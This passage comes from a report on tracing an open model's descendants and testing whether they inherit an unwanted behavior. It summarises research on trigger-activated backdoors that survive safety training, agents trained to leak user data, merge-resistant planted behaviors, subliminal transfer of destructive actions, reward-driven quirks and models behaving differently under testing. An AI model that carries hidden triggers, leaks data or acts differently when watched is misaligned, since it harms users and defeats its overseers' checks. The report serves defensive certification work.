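The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. To work out the order, MoTHer uses *kurtosis*, a statistic that is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen observed that the kurtosis of the weights rises during pre-training and falls during fine-tuning. Of two closely related fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. An algorithm then chooses the tree that connects all the models with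 the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link along which kurtosis changes in the wrong direction.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen tested MoTHer on image models that they had fine-tuned themselves. It found 80 to 100% of the links in trees of 21 models and 79% in a tree of 121. It did much worse when Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues tried it on real families from Hugging Face, where it identified the right parent for 33% and 19% of the descendants of two small language models and 51% of the descendants of an image generator.

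Their own method reached 79%, 80% and 85% on the same families, mostly by adding rules based on how people use the site. In 99.73% of recorded parent-child pairs, the parent had the earlier upload date, so the method looks for parents among models uploaded earlier. It treats identical files as duplicates, and it assumes that quantized models have no children. Without this last rule, accuracy on one of the language model families fell from 80% to 37%, because a quantized copy is almost exactly as close to a model's children as the model itself is.

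These scores may be too optimistic for undeclared models. Researchers can grade a method only on known links, most of which publishers declared. A publisher who hides a model's origin may also disguise its weights. For example, reordering the neurons within a layer changes the measured distances but not the model's output.

However, a certifier mainly needs to know whether a model belongs to the family, which is easier than finding its exact parent. Even where MoTHer got some parents wrong, it sorted every model into the right tree, although Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen had supplied the number of trees.

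Derived models resemble the original less with each generation. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring system that combines the difference in two models' weights with their responses to selected inputs. For small image classifiers, a model's scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 with its parent, 0.54 to 0.57 with its grandparent, and 0.39 to 0.45 with its great-grandparent. Unrelated models scored between 0 and 0.20. If this decline continues, a descendant ten generations down might look unrelated to the original. Certifiers should therefore compare a suspect model with every known member of the family, and repeat the search whenever they find a new member.

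### Inferring parentage from outputs and likelihoods

Many companies offer a model only as an online service and keep the weights private. A tester can still compare outputs, as Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena did in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). The tester gives the suspect model and Heron the same prompts and counts how often both predict the same next word or word fragment. Models known to be unrelated to Heron provide a baseline. If the suspect agrees with Heron significantly more often than these unrelated models do, the tester infers that it is related to Heron.

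On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, this test found 80 to 90% of the true relationships, and 90 to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. The share of reported relationships that are real would be much lower in a search of the whole site, where almost every model is unrelated to Heron. If the test wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 unrelated models, a search of two million would produce about 2,000 false members. A certifier would need to narrow the search first, for instance to models of the same shape as Heron, and confirm each hit by another method.

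Some services also report the probability the model assigns to a given text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to infer which models descend from which. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and models derived from it retain some of the increase.

Suppose that someone fine-tunes the hospital's model again, on vaccination records, to make a children's clinic model. The tester measures the average log-probability per word fragment that each model gives to clinic letters and to vaccination records. For each candidate parent, the tester then computes how much higher the clinic model's values are:

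| Candidate parent of the clinic model | Gain on clinic letters | Gain on vaccination records | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's model | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Heron | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A true parent should differ from its child on exactly one task, the one used in the last round of fine-tuning. The score is therefore the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the size of the largest loss, whichever is greater. Heron scores low because two rounds of fine-tuning separate it from the clinic model. Swapping parent and child would turn the gain of 0.8 into a loss and give a score of −0.8, so the score also indicates which model is the parent. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score.

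Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 trees of seven or nine language models. With the actual training examples, the method identified 74% of parents, a simpler variant identified 84%, and a method based only on agreement between outputs identified 62%. With other examples of the same kind, the scores fell to 56%, 50% and 51% respectively. Guessing that every model was a direct child of the original would have been right 32% of the time.

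The likelihood methods also assume that the tester knows every task used for fine-tuning and that no model is missing from the tree, so the methods are unsuitable for finding unknown descendants of Heron. They are better suited to a company that has paid a contractor to fine-tune a particular model and wants to check that the contractor did so.

### Why distilled descendants are hardest to find

None of these methods is designed for distilled models such as Wren. Wren shares no weights with Heron, so the distance between their weights is meaningless, or impossible to measure if their networks have different shapes. The likelihood method assumes that a child starts from its parent's weights, and Wren did not. Comparing outputs is possible, but Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena based their test on the observation that *fine-tuned* models stay close to their parents, and Wren may have copied little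 from Heron beyond its answers about headaches. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues call the tracing of distillation largely unexplored.

The certifier therefore depends mostly on records. Some publishers do declare the teacher. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the site's base-model field covers distillation as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Data sets can provide another lead. In *HuggingGraph*, Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025) mapped 402,654 models and data sets, with 462,524 links between them. If the startup had published Heron's hundred thousand answers as a data set, such a map could connect it to Wren and to any other model trained on it.

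If the startup kept the answers private, the developer of an online model could still search its logs for customers who sent unusually many questions. But Heron is open-weight, so the startup could have run it on its own machines, and then the developer would have no logs. A certificate should list distilled models separately and state how the certifier looked for them, because the certifier can't infer how many there are from a search by weights, however thorough.

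### Estimating what the list misses

Ecologists who can't count every fish in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the whole population that they marked. This method, called *capture–recapture*, works with any two lists compiled independently.

Suppose that a registry of declared descendants of Heron lists 900 models. An independent scan, which compares weights and ignores declarations, finds 600, and 450 models are on both lists. The scan found 450 of the registry's 900 models, or half. If it also found half of the models that aren't in the registry, its 600 models are half of the family, so the family has about 1,200 members. In general, the estimate is

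N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (900 × 600) / 450 = 1,200

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of models on both. Together the lists contain 900 + 600 − 450 = 1,050 different models, which leaves about 150 that nobody has found. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 40 either way, at 95% confidence. These unseen models limit how confident a certifier can be about the whole family, however well the known ones test.

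Before comparing the lists, the certifier should match models by each file's digital fingerprint, because people often upload the same file under several names. False hits also distort the estimate. If 60 of the scan's 600 models were unrelated to Heron and absent from the registry, the corrected estimate would be 900 × 540 / 450 = 1,080.

A more serious problem is that the two lists may have overlapping blind spots. Laufer and colleagues found that models with no recorded relatives are also far more likely to lack a model card. If the scan relies on descriptions to decide which models to examine, it will tend to miss the same models as the registry. The overlap will then be too large relative to the size of the family, and the estimate will be too low. In the following example, the family actually has 1,600 members, and half of them are poorly documented:

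| Models | In registry | Found by scan | On both lists | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 700 | 480 | 420 | 800 |
| Poorly documented | 200 | 120 | 30 | 800 |
| All, without separating them | 900 | 600 | 450 | 1,200 |

The totals are the same as before, but now 550 models are missing instead of 150. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer here, because the two lists are independent within each group. A certifier could split the models by documentation, popularity and type, and see whether the estimated total rises. If it does, the simple estimate was probably too low. If the scan instead concentrates on models that the registry lacks, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

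Splitting the models into groups does not help count private copies. The hospital's model is on a server that neither the registry nor the scan can reach, so it cannot appear on either list. Even if there were 300 such models, the lists and their overlap would not change, and the estimate would still be 1,200. The estimate therefore covers only models that could have appeared on at least one list. To learn about the others, the company would have to ask the people who downloaded Heron, and it may not know who they are.

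## Judging which descendants are likely to carry the behavior

A certifier who has found a thousand descendants of Heron can't test them all thoroughly at once, so it helps to know which are most likely to carry the behavior. The best guide is how each model was made. But a behavior can also turn up in models that seem barely related to its source, as OpenAI's goblins did.

### How the goblins spread

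In April 2026, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward score. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. OpenAI used one of these scores to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. It had not meant to reward mentions of goblins, but when it audited the score, it found that in 76.2% of the data sets, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

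The Nerdy personality accounted for two-thirds of the goblin mentions. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers the model gave without those instructions.

Later models then learned the behavior from training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate them. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A model trained on such examples produces more answers that mention these creatures, and some of those answers can end up in the next set of examples.

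After GPT-5.1 was released, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 2.75 times as often as before, but the increase did not look alarming at the time. OpenAI connected this to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

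A certifier who tested only models with a Nerdy personality would have missed GPT-5.5. A certifier who trusted every model released after the fix would also have missed it, because GPT-5.5 had started training before the fix. For Heron's descendants, the useful date is therefore the day the builder downloaded the weights or collected the answers, which may be long before the release.

### Fine-tuning mostly leaves a behavior in place

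Fine-tuning tends not to remove a behavior unless the new data relate to it. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Malice in Agentland* with *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They trained agents to leak a user's data whenever a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them on clean examples, as an unsuspecting developer might. In customer-service tasks, the agents still leaked data in over 90% of tests with the trigger after thousands of clean examples. In web-browsing tasks, the rate stayed at 100% after fine-tuning on a clean version of the poisoned data set. The agents also got better at their ordinary work, at least at first, so a developer who checked only that work would not have noticed the leak.

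Reinforcement learning did not remove the behavior either. Boisvert and colleagues trained another such agent on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. The share of test tasks it completed rose from about 35% to 45%, while its leak rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

This is expected from how training works. If no training example contains the trigger, the behavior never causes an error, so nothing in the training acts to remove it. The hospital's model has probably kept the painkiller behavior for the same reason.

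Even training meant to correct a model can leave an unwanted behavior in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted behaviors activated by a trigger in language models, then applied the standard safety training of the time. According to a summary of the experiment in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the behaviors survived all of this training. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train against them, mainly taught the models to hide the behavior better.

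Fine-tuning can suppress a behavior when the data target it directly. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. They measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one the hint named. The rate was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after this training. Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions that contained such hints, together with sound reasoning and the true answer, lowered it to 5.9%.

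That is well below the rate in the original model, but the researchers knew exactly which hints to train against. They also found that later training often revives behavior suppressed in this way, so a low rate right after a correction is weak evidence that the corrected model's own descendants will also have a low rate.

For each fine-tuned model, the certifier should check whether the new data included situations where the behavior would normally appear, paired with the right response. A pharmacy that fine-tuned Heron on thousands of headache questions, all answered with generic drug names, may have weakened the habit without knowing it was there. The hospital and the storyteller's author almost certainly did not weaken it.

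The measured survival rates may overstate how often accidental habits survive fine-tuning. Researchers usually plant a behavior thoroughly to have something to measure, and in the customer-service experiment half of the original training examples were poisoned. A habit that Heron picked up from a few disguised advertisements could be weaker and fade sooner. Until someone tests whether the behavior in question survives ordinary fine-tuning, a certifier should assume that it does.

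### When merging preserves a behavior and when it dilutes it

The effect of a merge depends on where the behavior is in the parents' weights. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, write a merge of models that share a starting point as

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂

where θ₀ stands for the weights of the shared starting model, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that each parent's fine-tuning made to them, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of each parent in the merge. Suppose that a certain weight is 0.20 in Heron, 0.30 in the hospital's model and 0.10 in the storyteller. The changes are +0.10 and −0.10, and with equal shares they cancel, so the merged model has Heron's original 0.20.

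Heron had the painkiller habit before either parent was fine-tuned from it. The habit is part of Heron's weights, θ₀, which the merge keeps in full, so averaging the hospital's model with the storyteller should not dilute it. Merging dilutes only a behavior that one parent acquired during its own fine-tuning, because that behavior is in the parent's Δ, which the merge scales by the parent's share.

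Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured both cases. They used models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical model with the financial one, the result kept 83 to 96% of this broad misbehavior, whatever the proportions. When they merged the medical model with a harmless one, most of it disappeared:

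| Share of the harmless model in the merge | Broad misbehavior kept, Qwen2.5-14B | Broad misbehavior kept, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 77% |
| 20% | 62% | 45% |
| 30% | 37% | 19% |
| 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | about 1% | about 1% |

The broad misbehavior shrank much faster than the harmful model's share of the merge, and much less than half of it remained in an equal merge. This is good news, but it can mislead a tester, because the bad medical advice lasted longer. In the Qwen merge with a 40% harmless share, 37% of the bad medical advice remained, but only 10% of the broad misbehavior. A tester who asked only general questions might pass a model that still gives dangerous answers to patients. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, which they had scaled to the same size, so merges of complete models may behave differently.

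Dilution is also less reliable when someone has designed a behavior to survive it. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 14 equal merges of image generators, each including at least one generator with a planted behavior. The behavior was gone from 10 of the merged models and appeared in 0.2% of triggered images from another. It appeared in 48 to 100% of triggered images from the other three, all of which involved a planting method optimized to withstand merging. A certifier who suspects sabotage should therefore rely less on dilution than one who is looking for an accident.

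Merging can also dilute a correction. The corrected Heron is the old Heron plus changes that suppress the painkiller habit. If a hobbyist merges it in equal parts with the old storyteller, the result contains those changes at only half strength, and the habit may return. The merged model's page could truthfully name the corrected Heron as a parent, so a certifier might wrongly move the model down the list.

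### Why clean parents do not guarantee a clean merge

In some cases a merged model shows a behavior that neither parent showed. This would be impossible if a network's internal features changed in a straight line as one moved from one parent's weights to the other's, because every merge would then lie between its parents. For models fine-tuned from the same starting point, this is roughly true, and Zhu and colleagues give a limit on how far it can be wrong:

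deviation ≤ ½ · α(1 − α) · C · d²

Here α is the share of one parent, d is the distance between the parents' weights, and C measures how sharply the features curve along the line between them. The limit is highest for an equal merge, where α(1 − α) is 0.25. If one parent contributes a tenth, α(1 − α) falls to 0.09. The limit grows with the square of the distance, so parents that are twice as far apart can produce four times the deviation. A merge of two lightly fine-tuned siblings should therefore be fairly predictable, and more so than a merge of heavily retrained models.

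Experiments on whether merged models can exceed their parents have had mixed results. The merged models in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) mostly performed at a level between their parents, although some encoded more knowledge of grammar internally than either parent. Zhou and Rodolà tested whether models could recover a secret word that another model had been trained to hide. A model trained on two related tasks recovered it 23.7% of the time. Models trained on only one of the tasks recovered it at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of those models at most 12.6%, so merging did not reproduce the ability that came from training on both tasks.

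This suggests that merging seldom creates new behaviors by chance. But Zhang and colleagues also cite research on planted behaviors that emerge only after a merge, so a merged model can misbehave even if both parents passed every test. A certifier who has cleared two models should also test their merge before certifying it.

### Distillation can pass on more than the answers show

Wren picked up the painkiller habit by direct imitation. This works whatever model the student started from, because the behavior appears in the text it trains on. GPT-5.5 probably acquired many of its goblins the same way.

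A student model can learn an unwanted behavior even when only a small share of its training answers are bad. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), students trained on a few poisoned examples alone learned little or nothing of a triggered behavior, but they learned it when clean examples of the same kind were added. Adding only unrelated clean data did not have this effect. The student may learn what the trigger changes from the contrast between poisoned and clean examples.

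The startup might therefore try to remove every answer that names the painkiller before training Wren. Even this may not be enough. In experiments that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, a student acquired a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. This effect is called *subliminal learning*.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. A control student learned from numbers by a teacher without the instruction. Asked for its favorite animal,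 the first student generally named the teacher's animal more often than the control did.

The effect can be large. When the teacher favored a particular politician instead, the student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. The effect is also uneven. Some Qwen students named the teacher's animal less often than the control did, and lists of chess moves mostly worked less well than numbers. Gemma students picked up less of the teacher's preferences than Qwen students, and Ministral, a third model, showed almost no effect for any trait.

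Models may also pass on flattery this way. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) took a version of GPT-2 that had learned to correct users and fine-tuned it on number lists from a flattering version. At about 250 lists, its rate of flattery jumped to roughly 94% and then stayed near that level. This is weaker evidence than the reproduction, because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and the researchers scored flattery automatically by comparing sentences.

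### The steering-vector explanation

As a network processes text, each layer computes a list of intermediate values called *activations*. A *steering vector* is a list of the same length that someone adds to the activations to push the model toward a behavior, such as expressing a love of cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that subliminal learning mostly passes on one such vector.

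They first measured how the instruction "You love cats" changed the teacher's average activations. This change is the teacher's vector. It makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student trained to predict those numbers can reduce its errors by shifting its own activations in a similar direction. This makes the student favor cats too, because it is the same network as the teacher and similar shifts have similar effects in both.

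Blank and colleagues tested the explanation with three interventions. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the student's vector to an untrained model, it began to show the trait without any fine-tuning. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

The explanation also predicts which traits will pass on. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on Qwen. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the teacher's vector to the model never produced the preference, and students didn't learn it from numbers either. A company could use this as a quick check. If adding a single vector makes the old Heron recommend the painkiller to people with headaches, the habit can probably pass through unrelated data.

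A trait may also change slightly as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with a favorite color, animal or city, and measured how much the students' probability of giving each of 30 possible answers rose. Training on data from a teacher that favored emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. A student of Heron might come to promote a different painkiller, so testers should also look for similar behaviors, as OpenAI did when it looked for trolls and pigeons.

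### Unsafe actions that survived filtering

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that a tendency to delete things can transfer in the same way as a harmless preference for an animal. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete a file or an account. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as reading files and producing reports. They removed every plan that contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "purge" or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

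The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, for example "Dealing with a suspicious file", where it could either delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so results from a single student can easily mislead.

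Some of the increase did not come from the teacher's bias. Dang and colleagues trained another student on plans by a teacher that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions in place of deletions. That student still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, apparently because it had learned to act at once instead of investigating. In a more realistic test, where agents could look around freely and their actions took effect, the biased teacher's students destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the reversible teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model.

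A stricter filter made no difference. The researchers had another language model read every remaining plan for signs of destructive intent. It removed one of 1,200, and students trained on the rest were destructive in 41.8% of trials. The set of plans as a whole may transmit the bias. The keyword filter had discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the unbiased teachers' plans, so the selection of surviving tasks could itself carry information. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models lost little data to the filter and still passed on the bias.

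A certifier shouldn't treat a trigger as protection against inheritance. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the behavior at all. But Dang and colleagues warn that this teacher had a weaker bias to begin with, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that triggered behaviors can pass on subliminally.

### How many generations a trait can last

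A model trained on another model's output often generates training data for later models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls, had it write number lists, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on those lists. That copy wrote the lists for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. The researchers ran three such chains.

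The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate was 55.6% in the first generation of students and still 21.1% in the tenth. Most of the loss came at the first step, so a descendant many generations away may not be much safer than one two steps away. These chains favored transmission, though, because the researchers had picked two of the three teachers for how much of their output passed the filter, and every generation started from the same model.

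Vo and colleagues got a more worrying result when they removed Qwen's default *system prompt*, the standing instructions that developers usually put ahead of the user's text. The tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations still differed from the original model's in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added a student's shift to the original Qwen's activations, still without the system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers. These students are carriers by the definition used here. Testers should therefore try each distilled model both with the instructions its builder used in training and with none.

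### Must teacher and student share a starting model?

Wren started from a different model than Heron. If subliminal learning works only between copies of the same model, filtering the answers would have protected Wren. Researchers disagreed throughout 2026 about whether subliminal learning has this limit.

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists mostly failed to pass a trait to a student with a different starting model. They also proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough imitation step on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective, but the proof doesn't cover students that start from different weights. The steering-vector explanation also suggests that the starting model matters, because a vector's effect on numbers depends on the network. Blank and colleagues found that applying vectors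 from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. *Beyond Owls* found that a student could get better at counting letters from a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but only if both had started as the same Qwen model. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on numbers from teacher models that had a favorite animal. They counted how many students gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did.

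| How the student's starting model differed from the teacher's | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

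Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students above every control, so some transfer happened in every group. The effect was usually small, though a few students with unrelated starting weights gained more than 60 points. Many of the strongest results between different models came after training long enough to damage the students' general language ability.

Two studies of larger models also found some transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number lists. A Qwen student trained on these lists named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen students on a Llama teacher's filtered plans. The students chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original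 Qwen, though one of the three did so less often than the original.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the effect. It can occur without a shared starting model, but it is then usually weak and often too small to detect. The type of training data also matters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites research in which traits crossed between model families through ordinary sentences, which can contain hints that any model can pick up. Some students also learn from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, not just from its text. Using this method, Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

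A failed transfer in one direction also doesn't rule out transfer in the other. Tang and colleagues found that some models pass traits on well but acquire few, and others do the opposite. Ministral acquired almost nothing from a Ministral teacher, but that doesn't show how it would respond to a different teacher.

Researchers have also reported conflicting results about the training method. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only when they trained a small adapter, not when they adjusted all of the student's weights. Tang and colleagues did see it in one small model when they trained all the weights. Training all the weights may lower the risk, but a certifier shouldn't clear a model on that basis.

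### Ranking descendants by risk

The table below lists the kinds of descendant in the order a certifier might test them, starting with those most likely to carry the behavior. The order is a judgment, because the rates come from different behaviors, models and tests. It assumes that the original model carries the behavior and that the builder started from a version without the correction, unless the table notes otherwise.

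The certifier should test a model early if many people use or build on it, even if it ranks low, because failing to detect the behavior in such a model would do more harm. If nobody knows how a model was made, the certifier should give it the highest rank consistent with its weights and records. The ranking can later help the certifier decide how heavily to sample each group.

| Kind of descendant | Reason for its place | Example |
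|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact copies and quantized versions of a carrier | The weights are the same or nearly so, and no training has worked against the behavior | The phone version, if the merged model is a carrier |
| 2. Models fine-tuned on data unrelated to the behavior | Planted behaviors stayed above 90% after thousands of clean examples | The hospital's model, the storyteller |
| 3. Merges in which every parent is a carrier | Merged models kept 83–96% of a shared misbehavior | The merged model |
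| 4. Students trained on answers that show the behavior | They learn it by direct imitation, whatever model they started from | Wren |
| 5. Corrected models and their descendants | Targeted training cut cheating from 70.3% to 5.9%, but further training, merging or quantization can undo a correction | The corrected Heron |
| 6. Students trained on filtered answers, with the teacher's starting model | Destructive choices rose from 1.2% to 35.5%, with large differences between runs | A copy of Heron's starting model trained on Heron's filtered answers |
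| 7. Merges in which one parent acquired the behavior by itself | About 1% of a misbehavior was left in equal merges and over three-quarters when the carrier's share was 90%; behaviors built to survive merging stayed at 48–100% | A harmless model merged with one that someone fine-tuned on advertisements |
| 8. Students trained on filtered answers, with a different starting model | Effects ranged from none to a few percentage points in most tests | Wren, if the startup had removed every answer naming the painkiller |
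| 9. Merges in which every parent has passed its tests | New behaviors seem rare but are possible | Two cleared models merged by a hobbyist |

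## Testing one model, and measuring how often the test misses

Once a certifier has ranked the descendants, testing can begin near the top of the list, for example with the hospital's model. Suppose a tester asks it 3,000 questions about headaches and never sees the brand name. This puts an upper limit on how often the model could be recommending the brand, but doesn't show that it never does.

### What a clean result rules out

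Suppose the model names the brand in a fraction p of its answers, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that n answers are all clean is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np) = 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n

If a model shows the unwanted behavior in none of n independent trials, the true rate of that behavior is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). A higher rate would produce n clean answers in a row less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

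With 3,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.1%. A service that gives 10 million such answers a day could stay within that limit and still recommend the painkiller 10,000 times a day. The tester would need 30 million clean answers to lower the limit to one recommendation a day. The claim drafted earlier for Heron's descendants has a much easier threshold of 1 in 100, and about 300 clean answers to each set of questions can rule out a rate that high.

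The calculation assumes that the tester recognizes every recommendation. If the person or model judging the answers notices only 80% of them, the upper bound on the rate after 3,000 clean answers is 0.125%. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. A tester could collect 3,000 answers by asking 30 questions a hundred times each, but if the habit depends on the question, this is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. If only one question in 20 ever brings out the brand name, a random set of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of those questions.

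Asking 3,000 different questions once each is therefore the better way to measure an overall rate, but it can't show that a particular question is safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. One request asked how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they recorded one answer, generated by always choosing the likeliest next word fragment, and then drew 10,000 random answers.

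| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put about 63% of requests in the last column. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

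### Why test questions differ from real use

The rule of three applies only to questions drawn from the same source as the test questions. Testers tend to write short, clear questions and ask each one at the start of a new conversation. Real users misspell words, paste in their medical records, or mention a headache after twenty messages about something else. If one real conversation in five is of a kind the test left out, 3,000 clean answers put no limit on how often the unwanted behavior appears in that fifth.

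Angell and colleagues found that slightly rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) examines agents that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. A certifier therefore can't correct for the gap just by assuming that a model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in the test.

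The best remedy is to draw the test questions from real conversations, with users' consent. Only the hospital has those conversations for its model, so the certifier would need the hospital's cooperation.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Nobody can collect 30 million answers from each of a thousand descendants, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rates too low to observe. Wu and Hilton posed the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) for a very simple case: the probability that, given random input, a small model ranks a particular word fragment as the most likely to come next. They ran more than 4 billion inputs through models with one, two and four layers to find the true probabilities.

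One of their approaches searches for inputs that produce the fragment and then corrects for having searched. Another splits the activations from each of n inputs into two parts and recombines the parts, which turns n observations into n² artificial ones. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared these approaches on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, the search often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Recombination overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

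Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher one, and so on for six thresholds, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. The method had less bias than recombination, although its errors varied more from one output to another. But recombination scored better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A certifier would probably want that scoring, because an estimate of zero from a failed search looks the same as an estimate of zero for a model that never produces the behavior.

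*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies whole answers from full-sized models. It starts from the probability that a given question produces the behavior. Someone with the weights can calculate the probability of a specific answer directly, even if it is far too small to show up in a sample. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability among the questions grows predictably as the number of questions increases. The logarithm of that probability follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in questions multiplies the logarithm by roughly the same factor.

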